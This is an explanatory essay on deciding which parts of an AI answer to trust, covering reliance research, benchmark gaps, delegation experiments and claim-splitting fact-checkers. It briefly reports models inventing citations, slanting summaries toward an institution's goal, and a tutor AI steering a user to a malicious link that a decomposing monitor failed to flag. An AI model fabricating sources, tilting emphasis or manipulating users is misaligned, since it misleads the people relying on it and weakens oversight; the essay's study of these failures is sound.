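# Deciding which parts of an AI answer to trust, and keeping that decision open to audit

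## An answer with parts of unequal reliability

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what users type. People use these programs for legal drafts, literature reviews, computer code and policy advice. The reply usually arrives as continuous prose, but producing it may involve several subtasks, such as recalling facts from training, citing studies, copying figures from a document the user supplied, adding some of those figures up and drawing a conclusion. A model can do one subtask almost perfectly and another badly within the same paragraph. Selective reliance means using some parts of an answer and leaving others, for reasons that the user can state and someone else can later examine.

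The prose of an AI answer is little help in telling the good parts from the bad. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. They cite lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief containing six case citations that a model had made up. Invented cases have names and dates just as real ones do, so a closer reading of the brief would not have exposed them; somebody had to look them up. Fluency, length and speed are also poor signs of accuracy, though users often trust them, as the Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers.

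### Trust and reliance

Reliability is the share of a model's outputs on a given subtask that are correct under stated conditions, and someone has to measure it. Trust is a person's belief about how reliable the model is. Reliance is acting on an output, whatever the person believes about it.

Research on automation distinguished trust from reliance well before language models existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, started from the observation that automation often causes problems because people fail to rely on it appropriately. They argued that trust guides reliance, without determining it, when a system is too complex or its circumstances too unforeseeable for anyone to understand it completely. In their account, trust substitutes for an understanding that the user cannot practically get.

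Ibrahim and colleagues explain why people's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Trust shapes the intention to rely, but people's actions also depend on whether they want to save time, reduce workload, avoid risk or find out what the system can do. An analyst who doubts a citation may still paste it in when short of time, while another who trusts the model's arithmetic may redo it because office rules require that. It is therefore hard to infer what people used from a survey of their trust, or what they believed from a log of their use. Ibrahim and colleagues also define trust more broadly, as a willingness to be vulnerable based on good expectations of another's conduct. This is wider than a belief about reliability, which is easier to correct with data.

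Over-reliance means using wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing correct ones. Lee and See called the corresponding failures misuse and disuse, terms that Ibrahim and colleagues trace to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley. Passi and colleagues set out the possibilities in a grid.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
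| Output is incorrect | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The grid gives two percentages: the share of correct outputs that a user accepts, and the share of incorrect outputs that the user rejects. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who rejects everything scores the reverse. Both get a perfect score on one measure without judging the outputs, so either percentage is nearly worthless without the other.

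Grading people by outcomes can penalize sensible decisions, a problem Passi and colleagues take from work by Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's advice when in doubt is sensible. If the advice turns out to be wrong, an outcome-based grade still counts the acceptance as over-reliance, whereas a strategy-based grade counts it as appropriate because it is based on the AI's expected correctness. An auditor needs both. Outcomes show which errors got through, but they are a harsh way to judge a single decision made on good odds.

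Passi and colleagues note that most studies of reliance also treat an output as fully right or fully wrong. That works for a system that recommends one of two options, but a four-page answer is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. Lee and See had already acknowledged that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that they described it as engaging or disengaging the automation to keep the discussion tractable. A reader can handle a long answer by dividing it into claims, the smallest statements that can each be judged right or wrong on their own. Selective reliance means applying the grid to each claim.

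Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims and about 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong, if its stated confidence in the wrong claims is low.

### How far apart the parts can be

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, includes a table of scores on about forty tests. The model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam. Both test advanced knowledge and reasoning. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level questions that are hard to answer by searching the web; according to insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page, expert annotators answered them correctly and most non-experts failed. Humanity's Last Exam consists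 of hard questions from many academic disciplines. A user who had seen only the GPQA Diamond score would have expected far too high a score on Humanity's Last Exam.

Difficulty explains some of the 39-point gap, but it cannot fully explain such differences, because models rank differently from test to test. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific research workflows, and trails it by almost 8 on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI reported the best score from any effort setting and ran its own models in a research environment that may differ slightly from the public product, so ordinary users should not expect these exact numbers.

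Scores also change quickly. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *全球最强 AI 模型* that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, by Anthropic's own figures. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also uneven, in a way that matters more to someone reading a factual answer. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, ranked it second among leading models for factual knowledge. But the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also gives it a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. This rate measures how readily the model guesses when it lacks the correct answer, so it does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. A model can therefore answer many factual questions correctly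 and still be prone to guessing on the rest, and the reader gets the same kind of sentence either way.

A benchmark's name can mislead readers about what it measures. OpenAI's September table lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% (lower is better). According to the accompanying text, the benchmark tests for misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, so the score doesn't measure how often the model gets dates, names or citations wrong.

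Even working from documents takes more than one skill. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test on real spreadsheets and reports, in which the model must decide which figures to take from the files before it can answer. One task asks for California Medicaid's spending on medical transport. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt must be at least that high and is probably higher, since a question doesn't count as correct if even one of the five attempts is wrong. Copying a number that the user has pointed to is much easier than finding the right number, so a reliability figure for one task should not be used for the other.

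Benchmarks like these compare whole tests, but Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes unevenness within one piece of work. Participants used the model on demanding scientific tasks, and 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Anthropic rated the model highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was, and it cited literature that was only superficially relevant. These are one developer's judgements from one exercise, but they suggest that people can get real help from a model's work even when parts of it are unsound.

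### An invented briefing of 40 claims

In an invented example, an analyst at a town council gives a model the annual report on the council's home-insulation grant and asks for a policy briefing on whether to extend the scheme. The briefing contains 40 claims. Twelve are figures copied from the report, such as spending of £4.2 million on 1,400 homes. Ten are facts from the model's training, such as the year an earlier national scheme closed. Eight cite outside studies and state their findings. Six are calculations, including the cost of £3,000 per home. The last four are conclusions, including the recommendation to extend the grant for two years.

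The reliability rates in the table are also invented. A real office would estimate them by checking the model's past outputs of each kind. Expected errors are the number of claims multiplied by the share that the model gets wrong.

| Kind of claim in the invented briefing | Claims | Reliability | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures copied from the supplied report | 12 | 98% | 0.24 |
| Recalled facts | 10 | 86% | 1.40 |
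| Citations of outside studies, with findings | 8 | 72% | 2.24 |
| Calculations | 6 | 96% | 0.24 |
| All rated claims | 36 | 88.6% | 4.12 |
| Conclusions | 4 | no rate of their own | – |

Conclusions have no accuracy rate because nobody can mark a recommendation such as "extend the grant for two years" against an answer key, and because their support comes from the claims they rest on. Suppose the recommendation rests on one copied figure, one calculation and one cited study. If errors in the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.72, or about 68%. The recommendation might still be sound if one of the three were wrong, but the analyst would need another reason for it.

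For the 36 rated claims, the average weights each rate by the number of claims it covers:

(12 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.86 + 8 × 0.72 + 6 × 0.96) ÷ 36 = 31.88 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.886

So the invented briefing is about 89% reliable, with about 4.1 expected errors among its 36 claims. That is an average over many briefings of the same make-up, and a particular one could easily have two errors or six. If errors are independent, every claim is correct in only about one briefing in a hundred. An analyst who insisted on a faultless answer would therefore reject nearly every briefing, losing about 32 correct claims each time. An analyst who accepted the whole briefing would give the council about four false claims.

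An average accuracy of 89% is not much use for deciding which of these claims to trust. About 3.6 of the 4.1 expected errors are among the 18 recalled facts and citations, where roughly one claim in five is wrong. The 18 copied figures and calculations account for about half an error. The average therefore understates the reliability of the figures and calculations and greatly overstates that of the citations. It is within three points of the rate for recalled facts only because of the mix of claims, and the analyst could not discover this from the average. If the numbers of copied figures and citations were swapped, giving 8 figures and 12 citations, the average would fall to about 86% even though the model was no less accurate on any type of claim.

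The split helps an analyst decide which claims to check. An analyst with time to check 18 of the 36 rated claims will come across about 2.1 of the errors on average by picking claims at random, and about 3.6 by starting with the recalled facts and citations.

To get that advantage, the analyst first divides the briefing into claims and sorts them by subtask, because she can't use a reliability rate without knowing which claims it covers. She then estimates how reliable the model is on each subtask and decides which claims to accept as they stand, which to check and which to discard. To check a claim, she seeks corroboration, which means support from a source or method whose errors do not depend on the model's. Asking the same model whether it is sure would not count. She records each decision and her reasons. An auditor later samples that record to look for errors she let through, and does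 so again when the council moves to a new version of the model.

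## How people generalise from one task to another

Suppose the analyst with the invented briefing checks the 12 copied figures first and finds them all correct. She now thinks better of the model, which also produced the eight citations. But she has only seen it copy accurately, which is weak evidence that the studies it cites exist. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this a fallacy of composition, in which people see strong performance on a narrow task and infer broad competence, including at tasks they have not seen the system attempt. The inference often works for human colleagues because many human skills draw on the same general abilities, but a model's skills may not be connected in that way.

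*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how people generalise from one task to another. The researchers collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judged where else a model would succeed after seeing it answer correctly or incorrectly. These judgements were regular enough for software to predict. The researchers also found that, when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

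An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A weak model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but its failures are so obvious that people give it only 20, and it gets 19 of those right. A stronger model could answer 80 correctly, so people give it 70, and it gets 60 of those right. They receive ten wrong answers from the stronger model, compared with one from the weak model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison between particular models is dated. Experiments published in 2026 have since tested the same question using monetary stakes and delegation decisions.

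### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant with scripted answers. It was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in one of six orders, for 7,200 trials in total. Before each task, participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the assistant's next answer would be correct. In each trial they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate.

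These beliefs were closely tied to whether people delegated. When the researchers analysed belief and self-confidence together, a belief 10 points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and self-confidence 10 points higher with about 14% lower odds.

Earlier tasks affected how participants approached later ones. The table gives this carry-over, estimated in four ways.

| Difference in the previous task | Belief at the start of the next task |
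|---|---|
| Final belief 10 points higher (main model) | 3.0 points higher |
| Final belief 10 points higher (simpler model pooling all participants) | 4.3 points higher |
| Final belief 10 points higher, comparing each participant only with themselves | 0.4 points higher, not distinguishable from zero |
| Assistant's actual accuracy 10 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

The headline result from Biswas and colleagues should be read alongside an estimate in their appendix, which compares participants only with themselves and finds much less carry-over between tasks. This comparison removes the influence of people's general trust in automation. Someone with high general trust will report high beliefs at the start and end of every task, which is enough to make beliefs in successive tasks correlate. In the study, each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with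 a belief about 8 points higher at the start of a task.

That comparison probably gives too low an estimate, though, because each person supplies only two transitions between tasks. Anyone who happens to start the second task unusually high will tend to finish it high, then start the third at a more normal level, which lowers the estimate.

The estimate based on actual accuracy is the strongest evidence of carry-over, because the task each participant had just done was determined at random. People who had just done the 90% task began the next one about 5 points higher than those who had done the 30% task. Experience with the assistant therefore does carry over, but by less than the headline estimate, and people's general attitude to machines probably explains some of the rest.

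### How far one answer should move a belief

The experiment also measured how fast people learned within a task. The researchers used the Beta-Binomial model as the standard for how far a belief should move after one answer. The model represents a belief as a tally of imagined past answers. Someone who expects 60% accuracy, about as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, has a tally of six right and four wrong. Each real answer adds one to the right or wrong count.

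If the next answer is wrong, the tally becomes six right out of 11, and the belief should fall from 60% to 54.5%. The general formula for the step is:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (imagined answers + real answers so far)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the count of real answers includes the latest. Here, one wrong answer changes the belief by (0 − 0.60) ÷ (10 + 1), or −5.5 percentage points. A firmer belief, worth 50 imagined answers instead of 10, would fall by only 1.2 points.

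The researchers worked out how firmly participants held each belief by asking them, before each task, what they would think if the next answer were right and what they would think if it were wrong. Participants then revised their beliefs in the correct direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the formula required. In the worked example, their estimate would drop to about 57%. After ten grammar trials with three correct answers, the formula gives 45% and such a participant would still estimate about 52%, while the assistant's true accuracy is 30%.

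The benchmark is built from people's own predictions, so they under-reacted even by their own standard. Looser rules for choosing which predictions to use gave rates of 0.47 to 0.49. Noise in the hypothetical answers could by itself pull the estimate below 1, so "half" is only a rough estimate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that feedback never fully removes people's misjudgements of what AI can do, which is consistent with slow learning. A written count of right and wrong answers at least avoids under-reaction, because every answer counts in full.

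### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, since their benchmark is a user who resets completely before an unrelated task. This benchmark is too strict because an assistant that does well at one task may simply be a better model, which makes it more likely to do well at another.

Suppose that accuracy on tasks A and B varies equally widely from one assistant to the next, and that the two accuracies have a correlation of r. The best straight-line forecast is then:

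expected accuracy on B = average for B + r × (believed accuracy on A − average for A)

If r is 0.3, a belief about A that is 10 points higher should raise the forecast for B by 3 points, which matches the main model's estimate. Participants had no way of knowing r. It was negative in the experiment because the three tasks had different accuracy levels of 30%, 60% and 90%. After the 90% task, the other two averaged 45%, and after the 30% task, they averaged 75%. Expecting an assistant that did well on one task to do well on the next was therefore a mistake in this experiment, but it would be a reasonable guess with many real assistants.

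So the amount people carry over from one task to another is a fault only when it exceeds the real link between the tasks. The impression they carried over is easier to criticise, because it depended partly on their temperament and had only partly adjusted to the assistant's real performance.

A general impression also leaves out the formula's first term, the average for B, which can matter far more than the carry-over. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions. The model scored 98.3% on a set of short factual questions and 19.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

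Suppose the analyst in the invented briefing would have correctly estimated the citations' accuracy at 72%, but seeing the correct figures raises her opinion of the model by 20 points. If 3 of every 10 points carry over to citations, she now estimates 78% and expects 1.8 errors among the eight citations instead of 2.2, which is a modest mistake. If she had no separate estimate for citations and applied the 98% rate for copied figures, she would expect 0.2 errors and probably check none of the citations.

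### Errors on easy tasks and on hard ones

If people judge a model as they judge a colleague, failing at an easy task should lower their trust in it more than failing at a hard one. Earlier studies had found that people rate a system's accuracy lower after it makes easy mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such mistakes also make people use the system less.

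In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. A computer picked a price at random, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

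Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. This reaction looks muted, because the chance participants were bidding on is worth $0.45 with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time and $0.25 with one that succeeds 50% of the time. Its value fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by six. But participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

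Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference to bids. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). The data would also fit a real gap of two or three cents, which is not trivial compared with the six-cent effect of going from one failure to five. Failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them, on a questionnaire given before and after. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams lowered bids significantly more than five on hard ones.

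Participants may have formed a general impression from the number of errors and ignored where they fell, but average bids can't confirm this. Someone who learned the pattern perfectly would bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, so their average might barely change. Testing whether people generalise selectively requires comparing bids separately for simple and complex diagrams.

Anthis and colleagues propose that people can tolerate an odd pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. For example, people use calculators without hesitation, even though a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. The pattern in the experiment was fairly easy to see, because the failures depended on the complexity of the diagram and the tasks were ordered roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse. Readers have no such cue when an invented citation appears among real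 ones.

### Adopting suggestions, right and wrong

To study how people use individual answers, Xu and colleagues took 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident and showed 46 participants its two most likely answers to each, with short explanations. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The gap would be much wider if they could tell good answers from bad.

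The 61% includes some correct answers, because participants saw two suggestions and one could be correct even when the model's main answer was wrong. Of the people who adopted a suggestion in those cases, 22% got the question right, so about 48% of all responses to these questions repeated a wrong suggestion.

The suggestions did not make people less accurate overall. On questions the model got wrong, participants scored 19.3% without help and 24.6% with suggestions, a difference that may be due to chance. Most people would have missed these hard questions anyway. On questions the model got right, suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%, but they did not noticeably help people catch the model's errors.

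The effort of checking seems to explain part of this. The researchers read through individual cases and found that suggestions helped when they made the right answer quicker to verify, for instance by pointing to one idea to look for in a long story. On tedious problems, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion to avoid work they could have done correctly alone.

The same study suggests that a model's success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. In a set of questions that required web searches, the model missed 12 that most people got right, and all 12 needed only a single fact, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. Questions that only the model got right required chaining several facts together. This is partly a selection effect, because the questions people can answer tend to be simple. Still, a user who had watched the model work through a chain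 of facts would have had little reason to double-check its answer about the film.

Judging the parts separately doesn't always solve the problem. Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. On 20 of the search questions, accuracy rose from 45% for people working alone to 55%. On 17 transcripts where the task was to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, a tutor was steering its user towards a malicious link, but the model broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

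### What people do in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two large collections of real chats, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to contribute. (This is Ahana Biswas, not the Shreyan Biswas of the delegation experiment.) They used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, and carried on without visibly doing either in the rest.

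How often users questioned answers varied with the task. The researchers picked out the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, in which users queried or disputed at least 70% of answers. These made up 14.0% of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. People are evidently more suspicious in some tasks than in others, but we can't tell whether their suspicion is well placed, because nobody knows which of these answers were wrong.

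Questioning also clustered by conversation. A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. When Biswas and Lin compared turns within the same conversation, the difference was close to zero, rising to about 4 points in conversations with ten or more such exchanges. As in the delegation experiment, the apparent effect of one experience on the next largely reflects stable differences, here between conversations. Short sequences bias the within-conversation estimate downwards too.

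Users often had little to check the answers against. A phrase detector flagged appeals to research, experts or some other authority in about 32% of the answers, or about 21% after correcting for false alarms. Only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address.

The four studies record different things, and this limits what each can show.

| Study | Belief about the AI | What people did | Whether the AI was right |
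|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Recorded after every trial | Delegated or answered themselves | Known, and shown to participants |
| Anthis and colleagues | Inferred from bids, plus a questionnaire | Bid to use the tool | Known, and shown in the demonstrations |
| Xu and colleagues | Not recorded | Adopted or rejected suggestions | Known to the researchers only |
| Biswas and Lin | Not recorded | Questioned the answer or carried on | Unknown |

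Laboratory experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decide what each person sees. They can also separate over-reliance from justified acceptance because the researchers know the correct answers. But the delegation experiment gave participants the correct answer after every trial, which an analyst reading a policy briefing almost never gets. People doing office work may therefore learn even more slowly than the half speed seen in that experiment.

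Chat logs record people using real assistants for their own purposes, at a scale no experiment matches, but they don't record what happens outside the chat. If a user looks up a citation in a library catalogue, finds that it is correct and moves on to the next question, the log makes it look as if they accepted the answer without checking it.

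## Dividing an answer into parts that can be judged separately

An analyst who doesn't want accurate figures to colour her view of the citations has to pull the two apart, and they often share a sentence. The invented briefing contains this one, which cites an equally invented study:

> After the national insulation scheme closed in 2015, the council's grant insulated 1,400 homes, cutting heating bills by a fifth, as a 2021 study by Harlow and Pike found.

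She splits the answer into claims, restores the context each one lost in the split, and labels each with the subtask it belongs to. She then notes which claims depend on others and marks the claims that matter to the decision.

### One sentence, five claims

Grammar shows where to split an answer. Words such as "after", "because" and "which", and participles such as "cutting", usually join statements that could be right or wrong separately. The joining words also add claims. "After" means that one event followed another, and "cutting" implies that one caused the other. Someone who collects only the dates and numbers will miss these claims about order and cause.

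Each piece then has to make sense without the sentence it came from. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a program that splits answers into claims and puts inferred context in brackets to distinguish it from what the answer stated. If a sentence could be read in two ways and the surrounding text doesn't show which is meant, Claimify leaves it unsplit. The briefing's sentence has this problem, because Harlow and Pike may have measured bills in the council's homes or somewhere else. The analyst can record the finding for whatever homes the study covered and enter the effect in her own town as a separate claim, rather than pick the likelier reading.

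Someone splitting an answer into claims could keep adding context to each one indefinitely. Metropolitansky and Larson propose that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In one of their examples, a man defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but the claim should mention the podcast because a checker might otherwise find him opposing regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false.

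| | Claim, with restored context in brackets | Subtask | Rests on | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The (earlier) national insulation scheme closed in 2015 | Recalled fact | – | The closure, yes; the year, no |
| 2 | The council's grant insulated 1,400 homes (by the end of the year the report covers) | Copied figure | – | Yes, if far out |
| 3 | The grant insulated those homes after the national scheme closed | Conclusion (order of events) | 1, 2 | No |
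| 4 | Harlow and Pike published a study in 2021 that found a fall of a fifth in (annual) heating bills (in the homes they studied) | Citation | – | Yes |
| 5 | The grant cut heating bills by a fifth in the council's 1,400 homes | Conclusion (cause) | 2, 4 | Yes |

A decisive claim is one that, if false, would change the conclusion or the action taken. The analyst can test for this by imagining a plausible error in the claim. If the national scheme closed in 2016, the case for the council's grant is unaffected, but if it never closed, residents could have had their insulation without the council's money. Likewise, a count of 1,390 homes instead of 1,400 would add about £20 to the cost per home, while a count of 140 would multiply it by ten.

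Whether a claim is decisive depends on who is deciding. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a test of how models present evidence, counts a fact as material if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. The paper also points out that the same property can favour a choice for one person and weigh against it for another. A housing officer and a finance officer could therefore reasonably mark different rows of the table as decisive.

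Decisive claims need their own verdicts because a checker can miss a bad claim when the claims around it are sound. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting claims, explains that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, a checking model may pass the whole claim despite a contradiction in the third. Splitting only helps if the verdicts are then combined strictly. The paper uses a majority vote in one passage, but in another it says that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, the two supported parts would outvote the contradicted one, and the claim would still pass.

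### What a conclusion rests on

Suppose the briefing also concludes that the grant is worth its cost. This rests on one recalled fact (the national scheme has closed), two citations (Harlow and Pike on heating bills, and another study on hospital admissions) and one calculation (£3,000 per home). The analyst has already checked the copied figures that go into the calculation. Multiplying their reliability rates, as for the recommendation to extend the grant, gives the chance that all four supports hold if errors are independent:

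0.86 × 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.96 ≈ 0.428, or about 43%

So at least one support is probably wrong, although each of them is probably right. But 43% is not the probability that the grant is worth its cost. The conclusion could still be true if a support failed, and it could be false even if all four held, for example if both studies covered much colder towns. The full calculation needs two more numbers:

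P(conclusion true) = 0.43 × P(true if all four hold) + 0.57 × P(true if any fails)

If the analyst puts these at 90% and 50%, the conclusion has a 67% chance of being true. At 70% and 20%, the chance is 41%. The analyst can't get either estimate from any reliability table, because both depend on the subject and on how coherent the argument is.

The 43% figure also depends on the conclusion needing every support. If either study is enough on its own, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.28 × 0.28, or 92%, and the figure for the whole set rises to 76%.

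Independence is doubtful too, since a model that knows little about a field may well get both citations wrong. If the two citations were always right or wrong together, the figure would be 59%. With no assumption about how the errors are related, it could be anywhere from 26% to 72%. The figure is more useful for finding where the doubt comes from. Confirming both citations would raise it from 43% to 83%, while confirming the calculation would raise it only to 45%.

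### How software divides an answer

Researchers first automated this kind of splitting to grade models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model proposed the split, human annotators corrected it, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports.

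ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on a whole sentence would often have been partly wrong. The models in that study and ChatGPT's score of 58% are long out of date. Facts later in a biography were wrong more often than those near the start, a pattern still worth testing on newer models. Where it holds, checking only the opening paragraph will make the answer look more accurate than it is.

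In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which extended the method beyond biographies. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extracts claims, rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the scheme", and filters out claims that are irrelevant to the question. *ElementCheck* (2026) explains that SAFE then runs web searches for each remaining claim and judges whether the results support it. Song and colleagues argue that the filter also removes many checkable claims.

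Splitting can lose context even after the rewriting step. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from models' answers to 14 prompts. They judged 12.7% incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition about demand.

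Other manual checks are more reassuring. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed 410 claims, found that one misstated the original answer and judged that another 13 made no sense out of context. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary answers, reports mostly minor faults in 11 of 120 passages.

These checks partly measure different things. The claim that gold could fall by 20–50% would pass a test of whether a reader can understand it alone, even if the original text attached a condition to it. Anyone reviewing a list of claims should compare it with the original text and look for words such as "if", "unless", "compared with" and "among".

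If a claim is checked with all its conditions attached, one wrong condition makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments, which fails completely if only the year is wrong. Shortening it to "France has 64.5 million people" removes the year, but the claim could then fail against a source that counts the overseas departments. TriQua stores the core claim and its qualifiers separately and marks each one, so a wrong year leaves two of the three parts correct.

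On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 9 for a method that keeps the qualifiers inside the claim. The gain is modest, but the format works well in a spreadsheet, where the qualifiers can have a separate column. Partial credit needs care, because two out of three is too generous a score if the year is wrong and the decision depends on it.

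### Errors that no list of claims shows

An answer can leave out something essential even if every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Their score cannot penalise this omission because it counts only the claims in the answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who reviewed answers to scholarly questions noticed some kind of incompleteness without being prompted.

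Asking another model whether anything is missing from an answer is a poor check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes that commercial AI systems wrote from medical consultations. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrong allergy and medication details. Language models acting as judges did little better than chance at spotting omissions. The paper's hypothesis is that an omission leaves no text to examine, so the model has nothing to check. The detectors that worked replaced the open question with specific ones, for instance by listing the facts a note should contain and looking for each.

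Before reading the briefing, the analyst can do the same by listing what a complete one must contain. Her list might include total spending, homes reached, applicants turned away, other schemes still open and what else the money could buy. If she writes the list afterwards, what the briefing covers will probably influence it.

Her list can only contain what she knows to expect. TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of a compliance company, describes a model that finds the right regulation but misses an amendment or a second rule. The writer has a commercial interest in the problem, but the example is fair. Someone who had never heard of the amendment wouldn't have listed it. It helps to add items from other sources, such as the headings of the annual report or last year's briefing.

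Emphasis can mislead even when nothing is missing. Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 model configurations six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse. Each wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts they included. But in the summaries for the institution, favourable facts came before adverse ones more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model, and the wording shifted in the institution's favour. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900", which a fact-checker would accept. The models had little reason to drop any of the six facts, but a summary of a long report leaves much more room for selection.

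To check emphasis, the analyst can sort the claims into those for and against the grant, then compare how much space each side gets and which comes first. Crossing out words such as "just" and "only" also helps. If she asked for a briefing "to support extending the grant", she should ask again without stating that goal and compare the two briefings.

Finally, an answer can mislead by connecting true statements in the wrong way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events and had a model write them up as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, a man is violent towards a woman before they break up and she spends an evening out with someone else. Moving the evening out to the beginning makes it seem that she provoked him.

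The researchers measured how often a scoring method ranked the faithful version above the shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%. The same model scored 64.2% when it compared whole texts, the best result of any existing method they tried. Newer models may well do better with whole texts, but checking facts one by one cannot show the order they came in.

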